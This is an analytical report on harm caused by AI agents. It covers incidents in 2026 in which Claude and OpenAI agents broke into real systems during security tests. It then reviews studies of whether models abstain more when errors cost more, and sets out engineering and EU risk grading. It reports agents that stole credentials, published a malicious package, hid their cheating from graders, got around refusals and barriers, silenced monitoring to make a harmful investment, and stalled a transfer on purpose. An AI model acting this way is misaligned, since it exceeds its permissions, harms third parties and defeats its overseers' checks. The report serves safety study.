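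After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' task was to find hidden information by attacking a fictional company on a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm supplying the tests had left the connection open.

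In four of the runs, the fictional company's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took passwords and keys, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent stole and used to gain further access. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

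Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 transcripts at random, it would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six. The two victims it initially reached had not noticed the break-ins, although the earliest dated from April.

| Incident | Task | Harm, and who bore it | What could be undone | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture notes, 2026 | Update page numbers | A professor temporarily lost a syllabus and a year of notes | Everything | Accidental deletion |
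| Developer's database, July 2026 | Coding work | The developer lost live data | Part of the data | The agent mistook the live database for a test one |
| Swedish TV season, October 2026 | Not public | The producers and broadcaster lost the finished edit | Raw footage survived, and staff must recut the season | Disputed, and the broadcaster blames human error |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Security test | Hugging Face lost control of some systems and private code, and OpenAI had to rebuild its own | Systems and credentials, but not the copying | Misalignment and weak security, according to OpenAI |
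| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Research medical spending | Services Australia had to investigate and secure its portal | The weakness could be repaired, but the agent had already read the files | No official finding published |
| Three organisations, April to July 2026 | Security tests | The organisations lost credentials and, in one case, exposed live data | Credentials, but not the copying | Mainly misconfiguration, according to Anthropic |

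In the break-ins, much of the harm fell on organisations that had not delegated anything to an AI. The developers chose how to run the tests, while Hugging Face, Services Australia and the three victims in Anthropic's case had no say in the risk. A developer that considered only its own possible losses would have accepted too much risk.

### Error, misalignment or misconfiguration?

The companies whose agents did the damage reported most of the causes in the table. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour. When Anthropic published its account, it was discussing a similar review with METR. Australia commissioned a rapid review of the Medicare case, but the government released only the recommendations, not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

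OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report. The evidence for misalignment is strong. The test was meant to measure whether the agents could exploit a weakness themselves, but they looked for the solution instead. Some also tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, and said so in their written reasoning. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during training, when some of it was rewarded.

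OpenAI's agents also tried to get around barriers in other cases, so the company's description of the Hugging Face breach as an "outlier scenario" is harder to accept. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may have been rare, but the spreadsheet agent tried to get past the same barrier in May, and the Medicare agent dealt with a refusal in a similar way in June. By September, OpenAI's agents had entered Australian government sites at least four times, and another case in New South Wales came to light later.

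OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product. Even that reduction may be too small for a task where an error does great harm. For example, an error penalty of 999,999 requires a rate of no more than 1 in a million, so a drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would still leave the rate a hundred times too high.

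Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). The models were told to attack and wrongly told that everything they could reach was simulated. Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. A correct network setting would have prevented all six break-ins.

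The models still had chances to stop. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, but comparing three models in three different situations can't show that. Controlled experiments are needed to find out whether models take more care when the consequences are real.

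The misconfiguration made the break-ins possible, and the models' behaviour affected how far they went. Once one safeguard fails, an agent's response can be the only remaining limit on the damage, even if its alignment may have seemed to matter little while the other safeguards worked.

### Low-stakes tasks and high-stakes access

Agents working on page numbers, spreadsheets, background research and tests on fictional companies deleted a year's work, attacked an internal server and broke into real organisations. They had more access than their tasks needed, or found a way to get it. A company that judged the stakes of its AI uses by field would probably rank these jobs near the bottom, and medicine and finance near the top.

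The risk of a test is especially easy to misjudge. Anthropic now says that capable agents are a substantial threat even in a test range containing only fictional scenarios, which may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Developers also tend to remove safeguards for such tests to learn what a model can do without them. A security test may therefore combine a capable agent, instructions to attack and few restraints.

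This affects how to read the exposure figures. In February, Anthropic said many of its riskiest clusters were probably security tests, which suggested the real danger was smaller than the scores implied. By July it had found that its own tests had done real damage. A simulated attack is harmless only if the simulation is isolated from real systems, and a classifier that processes one tool call at a time can't determine whether it is. The February sample also came from customers, so it would not have covered a developer's internal training and testing, where the OpenAI breaches occurred.

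### What incident counts leave out

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. In 188 cases, a company's own agents caused trouble without any attacker. Cyera recorded real damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

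Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. In most of them, the agent ran a dangerous command without asking. But asking helps only if the person refuses, and 86% of Anthropic's testers did not refuse. Asking only before irreversible actions would make the requests rarer, perhaps one in 125 actions if Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is typical. People might then read them more carefully, though even early in a session only about 17% of testers stopped the dangerous command.

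Deletions account for nearly half of Cyera's damage cases, but they may be a smaller share of all the damage agents do. The owner of a deleted database soon notices, and in several cases the agent acknowledged the deletion. When an agent copies data, the original stays in place, so the owner may not notice. Two victims in the Anthropic cases learned of their losses only when the company told them. Bad advice from an agent may never be discovered. Public counts therefore overrepresent errors that are sudden and easy to see, even if slower or quieter ones do more harm.

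They also depend on what companies choose to reveal. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that developers can still decide whether to disclose a breach by one of their agents, which Australia plans to change. Many of the best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies searched their records and published the results, so a developer that never searched would appear to have fewer incidents.

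It is not even clear what unit to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to compile incidents from news reports. It lists Anthropic's break-ins twice, first as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and a month later as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The same events could count as one disclosure, two entries, three incidents or six test runs. A rise in the monitor's total might reflect more incidents, more reporting, or more articles about the same incident.

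None of these sources gives an error rate, because nobody has published the total number of actions that agents took over the same period. In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes that the two developers' disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern", but that they do show the risk is no longer hypothetical.

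### What the absence of a mass-casualty event can show

None of the incidents described here is known to have killed anyone, but that is only weak evidence about tail risk. After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, and the same rule works for time. If companies have used agents widely for two years without a mass-casualty event, we can be 95% confident only that such events happen less than 1.5 times a year on average. At 1.5 a year, the chance of at least one in the next year would be 78%.

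Suppose someone considers two views equally likely, that agents will never cause such an event and that the chance is 10% a year. Two years without one are certain on the first view and 81% likely on the second, so after two such years the person should lower the probability of the second view from 50% to 45%.

Counting actions instead of years doesn't solve the problem. The upper limit on the rate per action is tiny, but agents will take billions more actions in the next two years. The upper limit on the expected number of events in that time is still three if they take as many actions as before, and thirty if they take ten times as many.

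The record is evidence that today's agents, as currently used, do not often cause mass casualties, but it provides little evidence about uses that are still rare. For example, if an agent has never run a chemical plant, its lack of accidents there does not show that it could run one safely. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where people can usually test and repair the results.

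Small incidents can also mislead about the average loss. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the size of a loss makes it ten times rarer, starting from $10,000. (The pattern is invented, but losses from many kinds of disaster are similarly uneven.) The 137 damage cases in Cyera's count would then look roughly like this:

| Loss per incident | Expected number among 137 | Share of expected loss up to $1 billion |
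|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 123 | 20% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 12 | 20% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 1 | 20% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.1 | 20% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.01 | 20% |

Two-fifths of the expected loss would come from incidents so large that the record probably doesn't include any. If such large losses were much rarer, the record would be a good guide to the total. To judge which is the case, we need to understand something about what kept the known incidents small.

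At Hugging Face, the agents' aim partly determined where they went. They were looking for the solutions to a test and went where they expected to find them, so they would have had no interest in a hospital. By contrast, Mythos 5 did not choose the 15 systems that ran the package it published, and it didn't know that the security company existed. The registry's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, and until then the harm depended on who happened to install it.

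## Do AI models become more careful when errors cost more?

Anthropic's break-ins did not show whether models take more care when the consequences are real. Researchers have mostly used quizzes to study a simpler version of this question. They tell a model how many points it will lose for a wrong answer, let it decline to answer, and check whether it declines more often as the penalty rises. Declining to answer, like stopping to ask a person first, is a form of abstention.

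A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0, so the L/(1 + L) threshold for delegated actions applies to answers too. If a model is 70% sure of its answer and the penalty is 1 point, answering gains 0.4 points on average. If the penalty is 10 points, answering loses 2.3 points on average, so the model should abstain.

Researchers can also ask the model to estimate its chance of being right, then work out what it should have done given that estimate. This shows whether the model estimated its chances poorly or estimated them well but failed to act on the estimate.

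### Penalties with almost no effect

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran this test, which they call RiskEval, on models from 2025. The penalties ranged from 0 to 100, and the questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields). At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. But the models rarely abstained, and higher penalties barely changed how often they did so or how confident they said they were.

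The researchers then left the answers and the stated confidence as they were, and let the L/(1 + L) rule decide which answers to submit. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above and scaled for the size of the penalty:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
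| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

For GPT-5-mini, the rule removed 84% of the loss without any retraining. The remaining loss comes from misplaced confidence, because the rule submits an answer whenever the model's stated confidence is high enough, even if the answer is wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than half the loss remained. Even with the rule, all four models scored below zero, which is the score for answering nothing.

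Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, but this made almost no difference. They caution that a model's stated confidence may differ from its internal estimate, and that its decisions might match the internal estimate more closely.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same flat pattern in 11 models on maths, medical and science questions. With penalties of up to 100, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. Models trained to reason at length did no better. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to a common training method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that scoring, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and mentioning penalties in the prompt does little to change behaviour learned over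 thousands of training steps.

### When nobody states the penalty

In ordinary use, nobody tells a model how serious each error would be, so it has to work out from the question that a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong answer in algebra practice. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own error cost, which the models being tested do not see. Half the questions have no proper answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information.

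A right answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point. A needless refusal costs 2 points, and a wrong answer costs between 0.07 and 105 points, with a median of 2. Because needless refusals also have a cost, the threshold for answering a question that has an answer is lower than before:

p ≥ (L − 2) / (1 + L)

At the median cost, a wrong answer and a needless refusal are equally bad, so the model should always try to answer, however unsure it is. At the average cost of 5.1, it should answer only if it is at least 51% sure, and at the highest cost, only if it is at least 97% sure.

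Lei and colleagues compared 20 models on a scale from 0 (the worst possible system) to 1 (the best possible). GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most answerable questions, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest overall score. The published rates imply this breakdown:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 22.3% | 15.6% |
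| Answerable questions: needlessly refused | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Unanswerable questions: properly refused | 62.4% | 91.9% |
| Overall score | 0.730 | 0.823 |

Sol did better in fields where the stakes are low and lost more where they are high. But this is weak evidence that Gemini adjusts its caution to the stakes, because a model that was equally cautious about everything could produce the same result. Gemini handled 77% of all the questions properly, compared with Sol's 69%, so it would have won even if every mistake had counted the same.

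Lei and colleagues also tested the adjustment more directly by telling four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. Compared with a simple hint about refusing, this instruction raised one model's score and lowered the scores of the other three.

The estimates of how harmful each error would be are rough. Language models made them by comparing four questions at a time and picking the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm. Their ranking correlated at 0.71 with that of 25 students on a sample of 1,500 questions. The main comparison also tested the models with reasoning switched off. When the researchers switched it on for four models, which did not include Sol or Gemini 3.6 Flash, the models solved more answerable questions but refused fewer unanswerable ones. One model's score rose by about 0.03, another's fell by about 0.06, and the other two hardly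 changed.

### Evidence that models can respond

Other researchers have found that models respond somewhat to stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes two such studies of frontier models (the most advanced of their time). Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for wrong answers grew, though they still departed from the best rule. The models chose better when the researchers posed the decision without the question. Kalai and colleagues (2026) told four models how sure they had to be before answering. The models abstained more as this threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had answered nothing.

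There is also good evidence that models' confidence affects whether they abstain from answering. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mainly those it had been less confident about the first time.

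The researchers tested whether low confidence causes abstention by altering the internal activity of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

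Kumaran and colleagues then told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, although GPT-4o was too cautious. When it was 80% sure, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most often at the highest threshold.

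A stated threshold is easier to follow than a penalty because the model doesn't have to calculate L/(1 + L). This might explain why Kumaran and colleagues found that models responded to thresholds, while RiskEval found no response to penalties. The models may gauge their confidence well enough to use it, and fail only at converting a penalty into a threshold.

Moon's own experiments suggest this can't be the whole explanation, at least for small models. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on factual questions and stated the threshold in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% is equivalent to raising the error penalty from 1 to 9.

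| Change to the prompt | Change in average abstention |
|---|---|
| Adding a line that limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain", at a threshold of 75% | from 20% to 91% |
| Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, with that line | down 0.8 percentage points |
| Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, without that line | down 5.5 percentage points |

In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better at this comparison, but on their own answers, a higher threshold made them abstain only about 3 percentage points more often.

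Frontier models may do better, since the models in Kalai's study did respond to stakes. But a high abstention rate does not by itself show this. A developer who added the "I abstain" line might conclude from the 91% abstention rate that the model was being careful because the task was high-stakes, when it would be just as careful with a trivial one.

Imposing the rule from outside the model also has limits. Moon corrected the models' confidence using their record on similar questions, then used a program to choose which answers to give. The program allowed 46% of answers at a threshold of 50% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon calculated the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the results at a 75% threshold were worse than refusing every question. An owner who wants to impose a threshold therefore needs a record of the model's errors on the same kind of task.

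### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues propose changing the training instead. Their method, reinforced hesitation, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They first tried it on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth.

With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. The model abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so it had learned to abstain more where it was likely to fail. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

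The researchers then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult school competition maths:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

The penalty of 1 is a good trade because it nearly halves the errors and loses only one right answer in 100. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 prevents another 3.5 errors per 100 questions but loses about 25 right answers, or about seven for each error prevented. The increase is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

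Each of these models has a fixed level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, which would let an owner change the penalty from task to task. This model became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose.

Moon had similar trouble training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds. After training on two thresholds, the model answered about 1% of questions at a new threshold of 75%. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same instruction removed that caution too.

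Training can therefore make a model more careful, but it does not yet reliably make the model more careful when more is at stake. A company that uses one model both to draft emails and to change live orders would need a separately trained version for the orders, or some control outside the model.

### From answers to actions

A quiz tests whether a model holds back when it is unsure, but an agent can also do harm knowingly. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 16 simulated dilemmas in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. In one, a patient has mild knee arthritis. Medical guidelines recommend physiotherapy, but the clinic using the agent wants more surgical referrals.

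Each agent had three proper tools and three harmful ones. A run counted as misaligned if the agent took the harmful final action, such as falsifying records to hide a breach. Gemini 3 Flash generated the scenarios and simulated the agent's environment.

The share of misaligned runs ranged from 22% for GPT-5.1 to 98% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures don't estimate everyday behaviour, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke misconduct and sometimes instructed the agent to put an organisation's interests first even if that meant bypassing restrictions. An agent that obeys such an instruction is directly aligned with its operator, though not with the patient. In a follow-up test with softer wording, the rate fell from 70.3% to 44.2%.

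The follow-up tests on Qwen3-235B also varied the stakes. High stakes meant deaths, huge financial losses or major system failures, and low stakes meant small fines or minor inconvenience.

| Response to harmful tools | Misaligned at high stakes | Misaligned at low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| The system gave a strong warning but allowed the action | 70.3% | 88.2% |
| The system blocked the action | 79.7% | 68.4% |

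With warnings, the agent was more careful at high stakes, although it still chose the harmful ending in seven out of ten runs. With blocking, it was less careful at high stakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect of stakes depends on how strongly the environment resists.

The reversal may partly reflect the counting method. With blocking, the agent avoided every harmful tool in 19.6% of runs at high stakes and 8.9% at low stakes. So in this version too, the agent was more likely to try something harmful at low stakes, but it was also more likely to stop before the final action.

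Neither result is very reliable. Both experiments included a setting with high stakes and strong warnings, where the misaligned share was 70.3% in one and 90.8% in the other. That gap is larger than the effect of stakes in either experiment. Each level of stakes also had its own newly generated scenarios, which may have differed in other ways, such as how tempting the harmful action was.

Whether the system blocked the agent had a more consistent effect. When mild warnings replaced the blocks, the misaligned share rose from 64.1% to 98.7% in the experiment behind the first row and from 79.7% to 93.5% in the other. Owners therefore have better evidence for restricting what an agent can do than for expecting it to notice that a task is dangerous.

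### Do quiz results predict behaviour with real authority?

None of these experiments tested whether a model's response to quiz penalties predicts what it does when it can act. A rough comparison is possible because three models appear in both UtilityBench and the agent simulations:

| Model | UtilityBench score (higher is better) | Misaligned runs as an agent (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.813 | 98.2% |
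| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.751 | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.717 | 22.4% |

The three models' ranking on the quiz was the reverse of their ranking as agents. An exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six, and the two studies used very different settings. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that a model that handles high-stakes questions well can be trusted with high-stakes actions.

There are also reasons to expect quizzes and delegated tasks to differ. In a quiz, a model usually goes wrong because it lacks information. In one of the simulations, Gemini 3 Flash identified an investment as highly unsuitable for a client, then overrode the suitability checks, silenced the monitoring and put the client's $450,000 into it. Better-calibrated confidence would not have helped, because the agent's assessment of the investment was already correct. Penalties for wrong answers address mistakes,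 but here the agent pursued a wrong aim, even if that aim came from its instructions.

An agent also has to recognise that something is at stake. Mythos 5 persuaded itself that the internet was not real before it published its malicious package, so even a model that is very careful with real systems could do harm by mistaking them for simulated ones. The experiments could also overstate how reckless models are, because the simulated agents had no real authority and a model that suspects this may take less care than it would in deployment.

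### The cost of too much caution

Most quiz scoring doesn't penalize abstention, but someone who gets no answer has to look elsewhere. UtilityBench deducts 2 points for a needless refusal, and the size of that penalty affects which model scores higher. If every wrong answer lost the average of 5.1 points, Sol would overtake Gemini 3.6 Flash on average points once the penalty for a needless refusal exceeded about 10 points. On the answerable questions alone, Sol would overtake it at a penalty of about 1 point. Gemini's caution therefore helps its score mainly because half the questions have no proper answer, which is probably a much larger share than most services receive.

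Passing refused questions to another model can reduce the number left unanswered. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each logic puzzle to their most cautious model first, and whenever a model abstained, they passed the puzzle to a less cautious one. This solved 88.1% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 attempts. But the last model in the chain almost never abstains, so it guesses at the puzzles that all the others refused. That is fine for puzzles, but where errors have serious consequences, a person should handle the last step.

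But people have limited attention. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as the number of permission requests grew, so if an agent asks about everything, people may scrutinize the important requests less.

An agent can also cause harm by doing nothing in the middle of a task. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, a customer asked a bank's agent to move $840,000 to an outside broker before a deadline. The transfer risked pushing the bank below its required level of liquid funds. When told in its instructions that it would be held responsible for the outcome, the agent repeated the same two compliance checks until the simulation timed out, without approving or rejecting the transfer. It noted in its written reasoning that the delay would keep the money in the bank past the customer's deadline.

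## How do engineers and regulators grade uses of AI by possible harm?

If a model doesn't reliably take more care when more is at stake, someone has to judge the stakes in advance and decide how much care the task needs. Engineers have long done this for cars, chemical plants and aircraft by sorting possible failures into grades, each of which requires a certain amount of testing, review and backup equipment. Governments have adopted a similar approach for AI by sorting uses into risk tiers, with greater duties for uses that could cause more harm.

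### How carmakers grade a hazard

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers score each hazard on three scales:

| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0, no injuries | S3, fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones with survival uncertain |
| Exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) | E0, incredible | E4, high probability |
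| Controllability (whether the people involved can prevent the harm) | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

A table in the standard converts the scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D requires the most work. When none of the scores is zero, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

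The US road safety agency NHTSA published a study that applied this method to automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. One hazard is that the system steers too little and the car drifts off the road. The grade is B if the driver is paying attention and D if the driver isn't, although the fault and the possible crash are the same. The study cites evidence that a distracted driver takes about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and other evidence that the driver's attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road.

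The same problem arises when a company relies on a person to supervise an AI agent. Most of Anthropic's testers let the dangerous command through, so a grade based on an attentive reviewer would have been wrong for them. NHTSA also found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for automated vehicles, so the study gave the two most automated classes of car the worst controllability score, C3.

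Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, objects that guesses about exposure and controllability can give a severe hazard too low a grade. Suppose a driver leaves a motorway on a tight curve with adaptive cruise control on, and the radar stops detecting the car in front. Severity scores 3 because the crash could kill, exposure scores 2 because the situation is fairly rare, and controllability scores at most 1 because the driver can supposedly brake in time. The total is at most 6, which is below the lowest safety grade. Engineers must use the worst grade among the situations they examine, so the final grade may be higher. But where nobody has valid statistics, Van Eikema Hommes considers it most conservative to grade by severity alone.

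Borderline scores are harder to trust because a lower grade can save money. Krisper (2021) reports in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that lowering a grade from D to C can halve the development effort. The standard's examples describe one exposure class as a few times a year and the next as once a month or more, so an engineer who expects a situation six times a year could argue for either class.

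### Tolerable failure rates

Aviation engineers work with numerical limits. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, ties the permitted probability of each failure to its effects:

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
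| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The permitted rate falls by a factor of 100 at each step, so the expected loss stays the same only if each class does 100 times as much harm as the one before. The guidance also says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.

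The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing an overall target among the ways an aircraft can fail. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the aim is less than one accident in 10 million flight hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed only a hundredth of that total, or less than one accident in a billion flight hours.

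Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing a complete aircraft, because that would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and calculate the rate for the whole aircraft. Suppose two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 one-hour flights. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both computers, the rate rises to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit.

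IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, starts from the risk that would exist without protection. In an example from the IEC (2022), the body that publishes it, an unprotected industrial process would kill someone about once in 10 years, and a safety function that makes this 80 times rarer reduces it to once in 800 years. The standard has four safety integrity levels, the first covering reductions of between 10 and 100 times. Each further level covers reductions ten times larger, up to 100,000 times at level 4. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, states that one dangerous failure in a billion hours is the lowest rate anyone can claim for a system in continuous or frequent use.

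### Failure rates for software and learned systems

These calculations work best for parts that wear out at random. The IEC contrasts such failures with systematic ones, which come from mistakes in specification, design, software or maintenance. It cites a British study of 34 accidents and near misses involving control systems, in which 44% of the primary causes were errors in the specification, meaning the equipment did what its designers had specified but the specification was wrong.

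Software fails systematically, so aviation engineers don't assign it a failure rate. Van Eikema Hommes explains that the aviation software standard DO-178C grades software only by how severe the effects of a failure could be, and rejects reliability calculations borrowed from hardware. The FAA likewise bases the required rigor of development on the severity of a possible malfunction when a system is too complex to test exhaustively. Developers identify every requirement, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design keeps the effects of faults contained.

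Both methods are harder to apply to learned systems. A neural network doesn't wear out, and every copy has the same flaws, so its failure rate depends heavily on which inputs it receives. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a harmful request can greatly change a model's estimated chance of complying, so no single figure could serve as the model's failure rate in an aircraft calculation. The development process is also hard to apply, because nobody can write a complete list of requirements for an assistant that will accept almost any instruction.

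Engineers can avoid part of the problem by grading a simple safeguard instead of the model. In another IEC example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The valve protects the vessel whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI is running the plant. A bank could let an agent pay bills and have a separate program reject any payment above $500. The bank can test that program thoroughly even if it can't test the agent. But this works only if the agent can't change the limit or split a large payment into small ones. OpenAI's agents showed that capable models may look for a way around a barrier.

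### What a risk matrix hides

Many organisations have no failure rates at all and use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, argued in 2008 that these ratings can be worse than guesses. Take a matrix that counts a loss as high above $500,000 and a yearly probability as high above 50%:

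| Hazard | Loss | Chance in a year | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600,000 (high) | 15% (low) | Medium | $90,000 |
| B | $400,000 (low) | 35% (low) | Low | $140,000 |

The matrix puts A first, but B is expected to cost more. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's general version, in which severe events are rarer:

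frequency = z − severity

Severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, partly because people work hard to prevent them. Suppose that frequency and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75, and that a hazard is rated low if both are below 0.5 and medium if one is above 0.5. Every low-rated hazard then has an expected loss (frequency × severity) above 0.125, and every medium-rated hazard has one below it. A manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would therefore have the order backwards.

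A matrix can also underrate small losses that happen very often. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks, graded under a US military standard. A leak that spills an ounce five times an hour gets a medium rating, while one that spills 10 pounds once a week gets a high rating. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much, but both leaks are in the top frequency class, so the matrix can't show the difference in frequency. An AI that makes a tiny error in every conversation could get too low a rating for the same reason.

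Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The matrix ranked the real infections sensibly, and mistakes appeared only when the researchers added invented cases that fitted the same trend. But within the low class, the largest risk was 1,000 times the smallest. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. That seems fair, and it is a reason to be cautious about legal tiers, which are usually even coarser.

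### The European Union's tiers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a system mainly by what its provider intends it for:

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, assessing credit, AI in medical devices | Risk management, data checks, documentation, logs, human oversight, tests of accuracy and security |
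| Lighter duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content |
| Everything else | Spam filters, most office software | Almost none specific to the use |

A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it qualifies if it is, or is part of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. Under Article 6(2), it qualifies if it has a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education, policing and essential services.

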